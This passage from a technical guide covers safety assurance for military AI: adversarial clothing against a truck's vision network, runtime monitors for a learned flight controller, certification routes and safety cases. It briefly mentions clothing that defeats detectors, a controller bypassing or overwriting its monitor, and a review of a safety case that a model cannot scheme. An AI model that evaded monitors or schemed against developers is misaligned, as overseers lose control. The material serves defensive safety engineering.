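If a clothing company had chosen the same pattern for its looks, the safety team would be responsible for the problem. The visitor would face the same danger, and most of the remedies would be the same. After a collision, investigators might not know for weeks whether anyone had chosen the pattern to manipulate the system, so the hazard record should not depend on intent.

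### Separate processes with a formal hand-over

Keeping the safety and security processes separate lets each team do the work it knows. Security staff may have secret information about opponents that they cannot share with a contractor's safety engineers. The safety team can also keep guesses about those opponents out of its probability levels.

Civil aviation has a similar arrangement under DO-326A (ED-202A in Europe), a 2014 airworthiness security standard. It sets out a security process that runs alongside the safety process. Security engineers take the severity of each failure from the safety assessment and assess whether an attack could cause that failure and how well the aircraft would resist. A companion standard, DO-356A (ED-203A in Europe), provides methods for this work.

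Handing an item to the security team works only if that team accepts it. DO-326A concerns unauthorised electronic interaction with aircraft systems, which it defines to exclude physical attacks. The pattern on a jacket reaches the truck's camera as ordinary light, so a security team with a similar definition could reasonably decline the item. The safety lead should keep the item open until a named security official has accepted it in writing and returned a result.

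### A cause in the hazard record with severity only

The truck's hazard record already has an entry for driving towards a person the network has not detected. The team could add manipulation as another cause, rate it Catastrophic and leave the probability blank. Kapusta and colleagues support listing manipulation as a cause, since they treat adversarial threats as an external cause of risk. This approach takes little work and keeps the problem visible to the people who can add a sensor or lower the speed limit.

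The software criticality index does not depend on a probability either, so it stays the same whether or not anyone attacks the network. The team can add manipulated pictures to its safety-specific tests.

The risk matrix needs a probability to give a risk level, and the risk level determines which official may accept the risk. A team might enter "Improbable" because nobody has attacked a truck yet, but that would lower the rating to Medium without evidence. Severity alone cannot rank attacks either, because cutting the brake hoses would also be Catastrophic.

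The entry is more useful if the team adds the probability that an attempt causes a collision. If the clothing hides people from the network 90% of the time, a truck with no other safeguard would fail to stop in 9 out of 10 encounters. Adding a laser scanner that misses one person in 1,000 would reduce this to about 9 in 10,000, provided that the clothing does not affect the scanner. Designers can make this comparison without guessing how likely an attack is.

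A second sensor is also a better safeguard than software defences, since *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one outfit defeated several of them. Wang, Xie and colleagues cite earlier work on deceiving or jamming laser scanners and radar, so a second sensor does not give complete protection.

### One joint analysis

A joint team starts from the harm and looks for every cause, malicious or not. Mutuel recommends STPA, the search for unsafe commands described earlier, partly because safety, cyber and software specialists can use it together. For the truck, failing to command a stop while a person is in the path is unsafe whether the cause is a rain poncho, a hostile pattern or a tampered file.

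This approach can also reveal conflicts between safety and security measures. If the truck stops whenever it might have seen a person, a thief could stop it with a cardboard figure. If the security team asks for a higher detection threshold to prevent this, the truck will miss more real people. With separate analyses, each team could approve its own measure without noticing the conflict.

Mutuel's briefing leaves "bad actors" off its example list of stakeholders. That is reasonable, because stakeholders are the people whose losses the analysis is meant to prevent, and the briefing includes threats in its diagrams of the system's surroundings. But the final step tells analysts to consider all stakeholders and all controllers in the equipment, and an attacker is neither. It also covers "all risk sources", which should include attackers, but a hurried team could overlook them. The truck's team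 should draw the attacker on its control diagram as someone who can change what the camera sees.

The evidence for joint analysis is thin. Mutuel gives no example of an attack that separate teams had missed and the Army's joint work found. Joint sessions also take up scarce specialists' time, and two officials still have to approve the results.

For the truck, the joint session is worth holding for Catastrophic hazards because it is the only one of the three options that makes somebody responsible for examining the jacket as both a safety hazard and a security threat. The team can then put the results in the hazard record and ask the security official to assess who might attack. The hazard keeps at least the probability level that its accidental causes justify, and the official who accepts the risk sees the attack results beside it. The entry might look like this.

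| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The truck drives towards a person the network has not detected |
| Cause | Clothing that hides the wearer from the camera, by accident or on purpose |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Accidental cause | Probability based on what people wear on the base and how often the network misses them |
| Deliberate cause | No probability level; chance of a collision if somebody tries, with and without the scanner |
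| Responsible people | Safety lead for the entry; named security official for the threat assessment |
| Review when | The base buys new clothing, researchers publish a stronger attack, or the security official reports a new threat |

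## Obtaining airworthiness approval for a learned flight function

Suppose the base also buys an uncrewed cargo aircraft to carry medical supplies to an outpost. A neural network flies it, turning measurements of height, speed, position and attitude into commands to roll, climb or descend. The developers trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions in a simulator and the training program adjusts its weights to favour actions that earn a high score. A crash could kill someone on the ground, so the hazard is Catastrophic, like the truck's. The aircraft also needs an airworthiness approval, of which a hazard rating is only one part.

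### Criteria instead of risk levels

Under MIL-STD-882E, a programme rates each hazard and asks an official to accept the risk that remains. For airworthiness, a technical authority judges the aircraft against the criteria in MIL-HDBK-516, whose revision C is the Department of Defense's *Airworthiness Certification Criteria* (2014). The handbook has separate sections for subjects such as structures, propulsion and crew systems. Section 14 covers system safety, and Section 15 covers computer systems and software. A thorough hazard analysis therefore doesn't make up for software that falls short of Section 15.

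The Department of Defense issues the handbook as guidance only, and nobody can cite it as a requirement. It takes effect through the certification basis, the set of criteria that applies to a particular aircraft. An older U.S. Air Force bulletin explains how this works. For each criterion, the basis specifies whether it applies, what standard the design must meet and how the programme will show compliance. The programme must record why it left a criterion out (an aircraft without propellers needs no propeller criteria), and it can add its own criteria if the handbook has nothing suitable. Judging whether the aircraft complies is a separate, later step.

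### What the Air Force expects of learned functions

The Air Force's advisory AA-22-02, dated 26 October 2022, covers every aircraft the service owns, leases or operates. In it, the USAF Center of Excellence for Airworthiness counts neural networks among "complex functions" and warns that such designs typically do not meet all the verification expectations for Section 15. Programmes that use them in safety-critical functions may have to develop special architectures and tailored standards and methods of compliance. The Center recommends consulting the Air Force's airworthiness engineers early in development.

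It does not explain which expectations a network fails to meet, describe an acceptable architecture or give a sample criterion. The FAA, the US civil regulator, is more specific about the unmet expectations in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*. It cites the lack of traceability from requirements to weights, and warns that analysts may be unable to identify a network's abnormal behaviour for an FMEA. A military programme could use this account to draft its own list of shortfalls before its first meeting with the authority.

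The Department of War published MIL-HDBK-516D on 29 May 2026. According to lesliehenry1, it drops the old criterion statements and keeps a standard and a method of compliance for each item. It also separates the checks a programme must finish before flight testing from those it can finish before operations, and sorts them into examination, analysis, demonstration and test. A year earlier, in *Preparing for MIL-HDBK-516D* (2025), the consultancy Dayton Aerospace expected the revision to remove most process requirements and give each standard a measurable target. It also expected existing contracts to stay with revision C and new ones to use revision D, without mixing the two.

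Neither account mentions learned functions. Dayton Aerospace also expected some parts to keep their revision C content until a later change, so a programme should read Section 15 of the new text before assuming anything has changed for neural networks. AA-22-02 states that it applies to all versions of the handbook, which would include revision D unless the Air Force withdraws it.

Measurable targets should suit a network better than rules about process, because a team can measure how a network performs but cannot trace a requirement through its weights. For a Catastrophic hazard, though, the target would be a failure rate too low to confirm by testing. The new split in timing may help more, because a programme could verify its conventional safeguards before the first flight and then collect evidence about the network in flight.

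### A monitor, a switch and a backup

The special architecture that engineers usually propose is runtime assurance. It has four parts:

1. **The learned controller** proposes a command many times a second.
2. **The runtime monitor**, written as ordinary code, checks whether the aircraft can still escape if the network keeps control a moment longer.
3. **The switching rule** passes on the network's command or replaces it.
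4. **The backup controller** flies one simple manoeuvre, such as a level turn away from danger.

Fighter pilots already fly with a system that uses the same logic, though it takes over from a person instead of a network. Ground collisions are the leading cause of F-16 deaths, partly because hard manoeuvres can make pilots black out. An automatic ground collision avoidance system compares the aircraft's path with the terrain, and if it predicts a crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

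Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, give a precise test for whether escape is still possible. Let h be the margin to the nearest limit, so that h is positive inside the limits and negative outside them. From the aircraft's present state, the monitor simulates the backup manoeuvre for the next T seconds and calculates:

h_I = min(smallest h along the simulated path, h_b at its end)

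Here h_b is positive or zero if the manoeuvre ends in a condition the backup can hold indefinitely. The aircraft can still escape as long as h_I is not negative.

The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the aircraft within its limits. Suppose the cargo aircraft flies at 50 metres per second towards the boundary of its permitted area, and its backup is a turn with the wings banked at 45 degrees. The radius of the turn is V² ÷ (g × tan 45°) = 2,500 ÷ 9.81, or about 255 metres. If the monitor and the roll into the turn take 2.1 seconds in total, the aircraft covers another 105 metres first. The switch must therefore happen at least 360 metres from the boundary. At 300 metres, the aircraft is still inside its permitted area, but the backup can no longer keep it there.

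| Part | What the programme has to prove | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Learned controller | It cannot bypass the switch or overwrite the monitor's memory, and it rarely flies close to a limit | It approaches limits so often that the backup flies much of the mission |
| Monitor | Its measurements are correct, and its model predicts the real aircraft's path | It relies on the same faulty sensor as the network |
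| Switching rule | It acts in time in all permitted conditions | It switches too late, or when there is no danger |
| Backup controller | It can recover from every state in which the switch may happen | It works from level flight but not from a steep dive |

This design is attractive because the first row is short. The programme only has to prove that the other three parts can cope when the network flies poorly, not that the network always flies well. If those parts can cope, the monitor may also justify a less demanding software control category.

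A shared sensor can undo the protection a monitor provides. Suppose the network flies towards the ground once in 1,000 flights, and the monitor fails to stop it once in 10,000 such cases. If these failures are independent, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million flights. Now suppose the network and monitor read the same altimeter, which shows a height 100 metres too great once in 100,000 flights. The network descends too far, and the monitor doesn't stop it because it also overestimates the height. The crash rate rises to about one in 100,000 flights, a hundred times higher. Giving the monitor its own altimeter, preferably of a different type, would remove most of that risk.

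The monitor usually switches too late because its model underestimates the distance the aircraft needs. The 360-metre figure, for example, assumes still air. With a tailwind of 15 metres per second, the same manoeuvre needs about 520 metres, because the wind pushes the aircraft towards the boundary throughout the turn. A programme can include the wind in the monitor's model, add a fixed allowance or forbid flights in strong winds.

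If the allowance is too generous, the monitor will switch to the backup needlessly. False alarms also add up across limits. If a monitor checks 200 limits and each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 flight hours, the aircraft will switch needlessly about once every 50 hours. That may be tolerable over open country but not on final approach to the outpost, where a sudden turn could be more dangerous than the hazard the monitor was guarding against.

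Singletary and colleagues avoid sudden switches by blending the two commands:

command = (1 − λ) × controller's command + λ × backup's command, with λ = e^(−β × h_I)

The constant β sets how late the backup comes in. If the margin is in seconds and β is 0.5, the backup has less than 1% of the control at 10 seconds from the limit, 37% at two seconds and all of it at zero. It keeps full control (λ = 1) if the margin falls below zero. Blending gives a smoother ride than a hard switch and leaves the learned controller some authority until the margin reaches zero. However, an accident is easier to investigate with a hard switch, because only one controller was flying at any moment.

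Like the wrapper around a commercial model, a monitor can enforce only limits that ordinary code can check. Such code can check height and position but not whether somebody is standing on the landing strip, so runtime assurance suits learned control much better than learned perception.

### The X-62A flights

The best-known aircraft flown by a learned function is the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16 at Edwards Air Force Base in California. In December 2022, AI agents flew it on 12 test flights, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Some agents fought simulated opponents beyond visual range, and others fought simulated dogfights.

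The aircraft has had a system of "safety trips" since the late 1990s, long before the AI was added, according to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, the system disconnects the experimental controls, steadies the aircraft and hands it to a human safety pilot. The test team upgraded the computers for machine learning but did not change the safety trips. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, said every flight test had counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

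This arrangement let the engineers change the AI quickly. An official told the Air Force Research Laboratory that the team could fly an agent, update it and fly the new version within hours without airworthiness problems. Edwards Air Force Base reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights. The programme later flew dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, about 1.1 seconds from a collision if that was their closing speed.

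These flights show that a programme can get permission to fly a learned controller without first proving that the controller is safe. They give little evidence of how often the AI would fail. Even if none of the 21 flights involved a dangerous failure, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 13% per flight. The Pentagon research agency DARPA (2023), which ran part of the programme, also reported some differences between the 2022 flights and the simulations, which matters for a network trained in a simulator. Most importantly for the cargo aircraft, the last safeguard on these flights was a skilled pilot on board. An uncrewed aircraft needs a backup that can keep flying and eventually land on its own.

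Singletary and colleagues tested an automatic backup on the same aircraft in September 2024. Over five flights and 14 test scenarios, a human pilot tried to break limits on height, position and load factor, which measures how many g the aircraft pulls. In one scenario, the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then dive through a floor of 18,700 feet. The backup for the position limits was a level 180-degree turn in whichever direction was shorter.

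The researchers report that the system kept the aircraft safe in every test. In the load factor test, however, the load factor went outside its limits of 0.2 and 4 g by fractions of a g, because the aircraft responds to commands with a slight delay. A programme could allow for this by setting the monitor's limits slightly inside the real ones. The overshoot also shows that the researchers' safety proof does not fully carry over to a real aircraft, since it applies to a simplified model of a point mass flying in still air.

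A pilot who is trying to break the limits is a reasonable substitute for a faulty network, but a network could issue combinations of commands that no pilot would try. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), some of the same researchers describe an earlier simulation of the X-62A in which an automatic monitor supervised a network. In *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection*, Dunlap, Hamilton and colleagues (2024) combined a network with a monitor on small drones that stood in for spacecraft. Neither study tested the combination on a full-size aircraft.

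### Civil and British routes

Military programmes often borrow from civil aviation, so the cargo aircraft's team would want to know what civil regulators accept. No civil regulator yet has a complete process for approving a neural network whose failure could be catastrophic.

| Route | Status in late 2026 | What it offers a learned function |
|---|---|---|
| DO-178C | In use | A method for the monitor and backup, but not for learned behaviour |
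| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Fixed networks from supervised learning, up to Level C |
| European guidance | Proposed rules and a proposed third guidance paper | Initially nothing at Levels A or B |
| US guidance | Agreements for individual projects | A start with low-criticality functions |
| UK military notice | In effect since October 2025 | Fixed networks inside a conventional safety architecture |

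DO-178C relies on tracing requirements to code and measuring test coverage. Neither works for a neural network, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer confirm in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. DO-178C still works for the cargo aircraft's monitor, switch and backup.

SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for the learned part, called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. It treats the network and the code that prepares its data as one unit, and adds steps for managing data and for training and checking the network. According to the committee's slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue covers only networks that stay fixed in service and learned from labelled examples, and only up to Level C, two levels below the one for catastrophic failures. The cargo aircraft's network is excluded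 because it learned by trial and error and its level is above C. A good monitor might lower its level, but the network would still be excluded because of how it learned.

The standard is also late. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and the committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 page now gives a target of 31 December 2026 and still lists the document as a draft. A study of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

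Europe is writing general rules first. Its regulator, EASA, will initially accept only functions below Level B that learned from labelled examples before entering service, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues. EASA proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to particular areas of aviation, according to Bailey's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). In June 2026, the agency released a draft of its third guidance paper, which is the first to cover reinforcement learning and aircraft that fly without a human present. Comments closed on 12 August (EASA, 2026). This draft is the civil guidance most relevant to the cargo aircraft, but it is only a proposal.

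The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its first notable agreement was with Collins Aerospace, for a small network that recommends a cruising altitude. Collins described the network, its training data and its test results, and it and the FAA agreed in an "issue paper" on what evidence would satisfy the rules. The function is only Level D because a pilot can ignore the advice, so the case offers little guidance on approving a network that flies the aircraft. Cofer, who helped report the agreement, works for Collins.

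Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the FAA has doubts about the joint standard, which it thinks focuses too much on how developers build a network and too little on how the finished network performs. The FAA wants requirements and evidence for properties such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in input and how completely the data cover the permitted inputs. MIL-HDBK-516D also seems to be moving towards measured results. In its roadmap, the FAA suggests that Level D may be enough for small uncrewed aircraft, even for systems whose failure could lead to loss of control. This is encouraging for the cargo aircraft's designers if the aircraft is small and flies over empty land. However, the roadmap is only a plan, and the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* listed no draft aircraft certification policy in late September 2026.

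Britain's Military Aviation Authority gives the most direct advice on architecture in its notice *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (10 October 2025). The notice recommends that early projects train a model on large, high-quality data sets and then keep it fixed, within stated operating conditions. It advises designers to make the learned part less critical, for example by adding safety monitors "developed using traditional techniques". For aircraft that need certification, the applicant should raise a formal review item and agree the approach with the authority. For other uncrewed aircraft, the notice suggests contacting the authority early. These aircraft may need extra safeguards, such as a manual override or a kill switch, if the system adapts in service.

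The British advice is compatible with the civil position. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA allows no reduction in a network's level simply because it is one part of a larger system, and that the FAA gave Collins none either. Being a small part of a large aircraft doesn't make a network less dangerous, but an independent monitor does if it stops the network's mistakes from causing a crash. A programme that wants credit for its monitor has to prove that the monitor does this, using the evidence on sensors, timing and recovery described above.

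Civil rules would not be enough for a military aircraft. In the Munich master's thesis *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) found that military rules for learned functions lagged behind civil ones, and proposed a NATO standard. Military aircraft refuel in the air, fly in close formation and make evasive manoeuvres. A monitor tuned for a routine cargo flight might treat any of these as an emergency and turn the aircraft away.

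The cargo aircraft's team could begin with a conventional autopilot in control and run the network alongside it, recording the network's commands but not using them. The team could then count how often the monitor would have intervened, without risking the aircraft. If it would have intervened once in 500 flights, the team could make a case to the authority for letting the network fly over empty land. If it would have intervened on every other flight, the network needs more training.

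## Showing that the work suffices by completed tasks or by a safety argument

When the truck's team has finished its analysis and tests, a review board has to decide whether that work is enough. Under MIL-STD-882E, the board judges software mostly by whether the team has completed a list of tasks. British defence contractors instead have to write a safety case, in which they argue, with evidence, that the system is safe.

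### What the board has to judge

A prescriptive standard sets in advance how much work is enough by listing the required tasks, and the board checks that the team did each one properly. This keeps reviews quick and consistent, but it depends on the tasks revealing the faults that matter, and several level-of-rigor tasks reveal almost nothing in a neural network.

With a safety case, the developer must say what would make the truck safe enough, and the board must decide whether to believe it. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (Defence Standard 00-056, 2023) requires the argument and evidence to make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

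Suppose the truck's team submits its comparison of five networks trained from different random starting points. A task list written for ordinary code is unlikely to mention this. The board can accept the comparison as extra work, but the comparison cannot replace a required task without formal approval. Under Defence Standard 00-056, the contractor chooses the method and must justify it in the safety case, so the board needs someone who can judge whether an unfamiliar method is good.

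Under MIL-STD-882E, an SwCI 1 task left undone always counts as a High risk, whether or not it would have revealed anything. When evidence is missing under the British standard, the contractor has to explain why operating the system is still reasonable and how to reduce the remaining risk. A good explanation can avoid pointless work, but a skilful writer may also be able to explain away a serious gap in the evidence.

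Under both approaches, the evidence comes from a contractor that wants the board's approval. A task list limits what the contractor can leave out, but the contractor can still do each task badly. A contractor writing a safety case has more freedom to choose favourable evidence, so the UK Ministry of Defence requires engineering work that can detect counter-evidence, meaning signs that the system might not meet its safety requirements. It also requires diverse evidence and an auditor who is independent of the teams under audit. The contractor appoints that auditor, whose main job is to check that the contractor followed its own safety plan. The ministry can appoint a separate auditor to assess whether the plan itself was good enough. The truck's programme would need this second kind of auditor more, because the first could pass a contractor that had followed a bad plan.

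### The AMLAS method

The best-developed method for making a safety argument about a learned component comes from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. At each stage, the team collects evidence and fills in a template for part of the argument. The method is mainly for networks that, like the truck's, learn from labelled examples before they enter service.

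1. Scoping: the team decides which of the truck's safety requirements the network has to meet, taking account of other safeguards such as a laser scanner. The wording does not yet mention any technology or measure of performance.
2. Safety requirements: engineers turn these into something they can measure, including both performance and robustness to changed conditions. In one example, the box a network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would fit. Experts or simulations then check that a network meeting the requirements would make the vehicle safe.
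3. Data: the team sets requirements for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, and produces separate data for development, internal tests and verification. The people who collect the verification data try to find realistic ways to make the network fail, and hide the data from the developers.
4. Learning: developers train several candidate networks, test them on the internal data and choose one. They record the reasons for important decisions, such as where they set the detection threshold.
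5. Verification: people who are sufficiently independent of the developers check every safety requirement by testing, formal proof or both.
6. Deployment: the team installs the network, tests the whole system in realistic scenarios and predicts what errors the network will make, so that the rest of the system can cope with them. The system must also monitor its assumptions in service. If the team trained the truck's network only on daylight pictures, for instance, the truck should stop when the light fades.

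A bad result at any stage can send the team back to an earlier one. For example, if the network misses people in bright sunlight, the team may need more pictures taken in bright sunlight or a different requirement.

AMLAS requires the team to connect each test to a hazard, which a list of separate tasks does not. But the argument for the network depends on the assumption that its allocated safety requirements are correct. If the team derived the wrong target for the truck's network from the fault tree, it could complete all six stages and still have a dangerous truck. Hawkins and colleagues therefore say that the safety case for the whole system must justify that assumption.

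AMLAS also doesn't set a minimum acceptable level of performance. One example requires a network to detect people with an accuracy of at least 0.93, which would be far too low on its own for a truck that is allowed to fail to stop in only 5 of every million encounters. In another, a car compensates for a detector with 80% accuracy by taking a majority vote over consecutive images. As with Pai's road-sign calculation, this works much less well if the detector makes the same mistake in every image. When the first version of AMLAS appeared, Hawkins and colleagues had not yet validated the process on their planned case studies.

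### A short argument for the truck

Suppose the base has fenced the truck's route, so each truck encounters only two people during its service life instead of 200. Testers have staged 6,000 encounters, and the truck stopped every time. The team's main claim is that a truck on this route has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a person during its service life.

| Supporting claim | Evidence |
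|---|---|
| A. A truck meets no more than two people inside the fence, on average | Counts from roadside cameras |
| B. The truck fails to stop in fewer than 5 of every 10,000 encounters | 6,000 staged encounters without a failure |
| C. The staged encounters resemble those inside the fence | Comparison of the test log with camera recordings |
| D. Every truck in service has the network, cameras and brakes that the team tested | File fingerprints and maintenance records |

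Claims A and B give 2 × 0.0005 = 0.001, which is the upper limit of the Remote range and leaves almost no margin. Claims C and D are the reasons test-track results should apply to trucks in service.

Claim C is the weakest part of the argument, because people who get past a fence are not a random sample of people on the base. Some will be repairing the fence, often on their knees. If the testers staged one crouching person in every 500 encounters, as on the open road, they tested only 12. A network that misses one crouching person in 100 has an 89% chance (0.99¹²) of detecting all 12.

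If one in four people inside the fence is crouching, that network would miss about one person in 400. Over two encounters, the chance of a collision would be about 0.5%, five times the limit in the main claim. The hazard's probability would be Occasional and its risk High. The team should restage the test with the proportion of crouching people it sees inside the fence, which means 1,500 in 6,000 encounters. The same network would then miss about 15 of them, and the board would know that the claim was false.

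A task record of "6,000 encounters completed, no failures" would not prompt anyone to ask who is inside the fence. Writing down claim C prompts that question, but a contractor could leave the claim out and submit an argument that looks simpler and more convincing.

### British defence practice

The British approach is older than the recent interest in AI. *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, by Menon, Hawkins and colleagues, reports that the 2007 issue of Defence Standard 00-056 already required a structured argument and diverse evidence. The 2023 issue adds advice on machine learning. If a contractor can't trace a requirement into the software, it has to offer another argument that the system meets the requirement. If an autonomous system behaves unexpectedly, engineers have to find out whether the behaviour is part of the design or counter-evidence. The truck's team would therefore have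 to investigate the crouching mechanic even if it had decided that the miss was not a software fault.

*Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a UK Ministry of Defence policy also called JSP 936, covers all of the ministry's projects that include AI. It requires teams to show that the training algorithm and data requirements together meet the intent of any requirement they cannot break down into code, and to include AI's particular safety risks in the wider safety case. A supplier that builds on somebody else's software or data has to argue convincingly that this has not undermined confidence in the result. The company that fine-tuned the truck's vision model would find that difficult without the original training records.

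JSP 936 does not prescribe a way to close the gaps that machine learning leaves in conventional assurance. Teams must match their effort to the risk from wrong outputs and must not use AI where the gaps present too much risk. Under the policy, a team may also be able to argue that AI is no riskier than the person or technology it replaces. If soldiers driving the same trucks hit one person per 50,000 encounters, that argument would allow 20 collisions per million encounters, four times the truck's present target. Under MIL-STD-882E, a comparison with human drivers would not change the risk level.

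JSP 936 suggests structural coverage of the model as one kind of evidence that verification was sufficient, but coverage shows very little about a neural network.

The policy is also ahead of practice. Its cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools were still in development. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* reports that the duties to monitor AI and renew its assurance have not yet become concrete contract terms. A 2026 review by Cockburn and Farrow, summarised in PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, lists eight areas of difficulty in applying the policy. One is whether the evidence and argument are adequate, so British teams must still decide how much evidence is enough, even with an argument in place of a task list.

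### The American framework of assurance claims

The 2025 framework from Kapusta and colleagues would bring a similar approach to US defence AI. Its main claim is that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk throughout its life. The work has three phases:

1. Prepare: the developer describes the system and its scope, divides the main claim into smaller ones, and sets out how reviewers will judge them.
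2. Establish: the developer tests the system, fixes problems and builds the argument until the responsible people accept the main claim.
3. Maintain: the programme monitors the system, controls versions and responds to incidents and new risks.

Programmes can reuse their existing safety and security records as evidence, so the truck's team would not need to repeat its MIL-STD-882E work. The most useful step is to agree, before the results arrive, on how to judge the argument, because it is harder to lower a standard that everyone has already seen.

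The main claim covers both usefulness and safety, so a gain in usefulness could hide a loss of safety. For example, raising the detection threshold would speed up the truck's deliveries but make it fail to detect more people. The team should argue for safety separately so that the board can see any such tradeoff.

The framework is only a proposal that leaves methods, roles and acceptable levels of risk to each programme, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that practical use will require more detail. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) finds that, on the Pentagon's software acquisition route, the more specific expectations for testing AI come from supplementary guidance rather than the core testing rules. A programme that wants an assurance argument should therefore require one in the contract and specify who will review it.

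### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Haddon-Cave (2013) led the inquiry and explains in a speech about it, *Leadership & culture, principles & professionalism, simplicity & safety*, that an exposed hot pipe ignited leaking fuel.

The Nimrod had a safety case that took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the inquiry report, as quoted in the London Review of Books' *normalisation of deviance*. The report called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". In passages quoted in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the inquiry found that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. The people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A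 failure of leadership, culture and priorities* says that the ministry outsourced the work to BAE Systems, whose task was to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, not to look for gaps.

This is the most serious objection to safety cases, because the people who write them usually know which answer the customer wants. The truck's team could easily make the same mistake. After 1,000 encounters without a collision, people on the base would probably think the trucks were safe. But the failure rate could be 3 in 1,000, and at that rate each truck on the open road would have a 45% chance of hitting somebody over 200 encounters.

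The British duty to look for counter-evidence is a partial answer. It works better if someone benefits from finding that evidence, so the truck's programme could hire a separate company to look for flaws in the safety argument and pay it for each serious one it finds.

The Nimrod inquiry does not support relying on task lists either, since it found that the safety case had become essentially a "tick-box" exercise. A team can complete a list without making anything safer, just as a network with random weights can pass a code coverage test. Defenders of MIL-STD-882E can reply that the results of the tasks feed into a new assessment of the hazard's risk. A list also reminds a team of tests it might otherwise forget. If an inexperienced team never thought to test a frozen camera picture, its safety argument might not mention one, and the board might not notice the omission. Even a team that writes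 a safety argument therefore has good reason to keep a list as a minimum.

### How well reviewers find flaws

Safety arguments are hard to review. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) explains that reviewers may have to dig the argument out of the documents before they can assess it, and that authors may assume reviewers know the system as well as its developers do. The arguments can also be very long. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) uses two industrial examples, one with 317 nodes (separate elements) for a car's adaptive cruise control and one with 506 for a protection system at CERN's particle collider. At five minutes per node, a reviewer would need about 42 hours to read the CERN argument once.

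Outside reviewers can still find important problems. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme (secretly work against its developers). Two reviewers each examined every element of a different branch of the argument, then criticised each other's work. The review found an incomplete main claim, poorly defined terms and unresolved "defeaters" (reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence).

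Such a list cannot show how many flaws the reviewers missed. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) sorts defeaters into seven broad categories, which could help reviewers know what to look for. But it draws on only six safety arguments, and the researchers selected papers that already discussed defeaters, so their sample is little help in estimating how common flaws are.

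The truck's programme could estimate how many flaws its reviewers miss by having two of them work separately. If one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. The true number is probably higher, because this method assumes every flaw is equally easy to find, and both reviewers will tend to miss the difficult ones.

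Language models can suggest further challenges, but people have to check them. The cruise-control and CERN study includes 171 AI-generated defeaters, and human reviewers scored each part from 0 (absent) to 2 (specific and reasonable). The truck's team could do little with a vague warning that "the test data may be unrepresentative", but they could use a warning that people inside the fence crouch more often than those in the test. *Defeater Cards* (2026) provides a form for recording a challenge, with spaces for the affected claim, the reason for doubt, the reviewer, the response and any remaining risk. The board could refuse to consider the argument until every card had a response.

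Nimrod and the DeepMind review are only indirect evidence about which approach is better, because neither compares an argument with a task list for the same system. A direct test would plant the same flaws in the truck's task records and its safety argument, give each to a different group of boards, and count how many flaws each group found.

### Letting the criticality index set the strength of the argument

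A programme can use both approaches. The Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), a British professional network, lists objectives for autonomous systems, such as tolerating inputs in service that are inconsistent with those used in training. Developers must provide evidence that they have met each objective, but their techniques can vary with how critical the system is, and they may argue that an objective needs only light treatment. Several projects have used the objectives, but the club does not yet consider them "proven through use". Similarly, under AMLAS, the independence of the people who verify a network should depend on how critical the network is.

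In a MIL-STD-882E programme, the software criticality index could determine how strong the safety argument must be. The ordinary code would keep its usual tasks, and the learned component might have requirements like these.

| Index | Argument for the learned component | Who tests and reviews it |
|---|---|---|
| SwCI 1 | Full argument, with a written response to every defeater | A separate organisation collects the test data; the government appoints the reviewers |
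| SwCI 2 | Full argument, with a written response to every serious defeater | A separate team in the company tests; the government appoints the reviewers |
| SwCI 3 | Short argument covering requirements, architecture and test results | A separate team in the company tests and reviews |
| SwCI 4 | One page stating the claim, the assumptions and the test results | The developers test; a safety engineer reviews |

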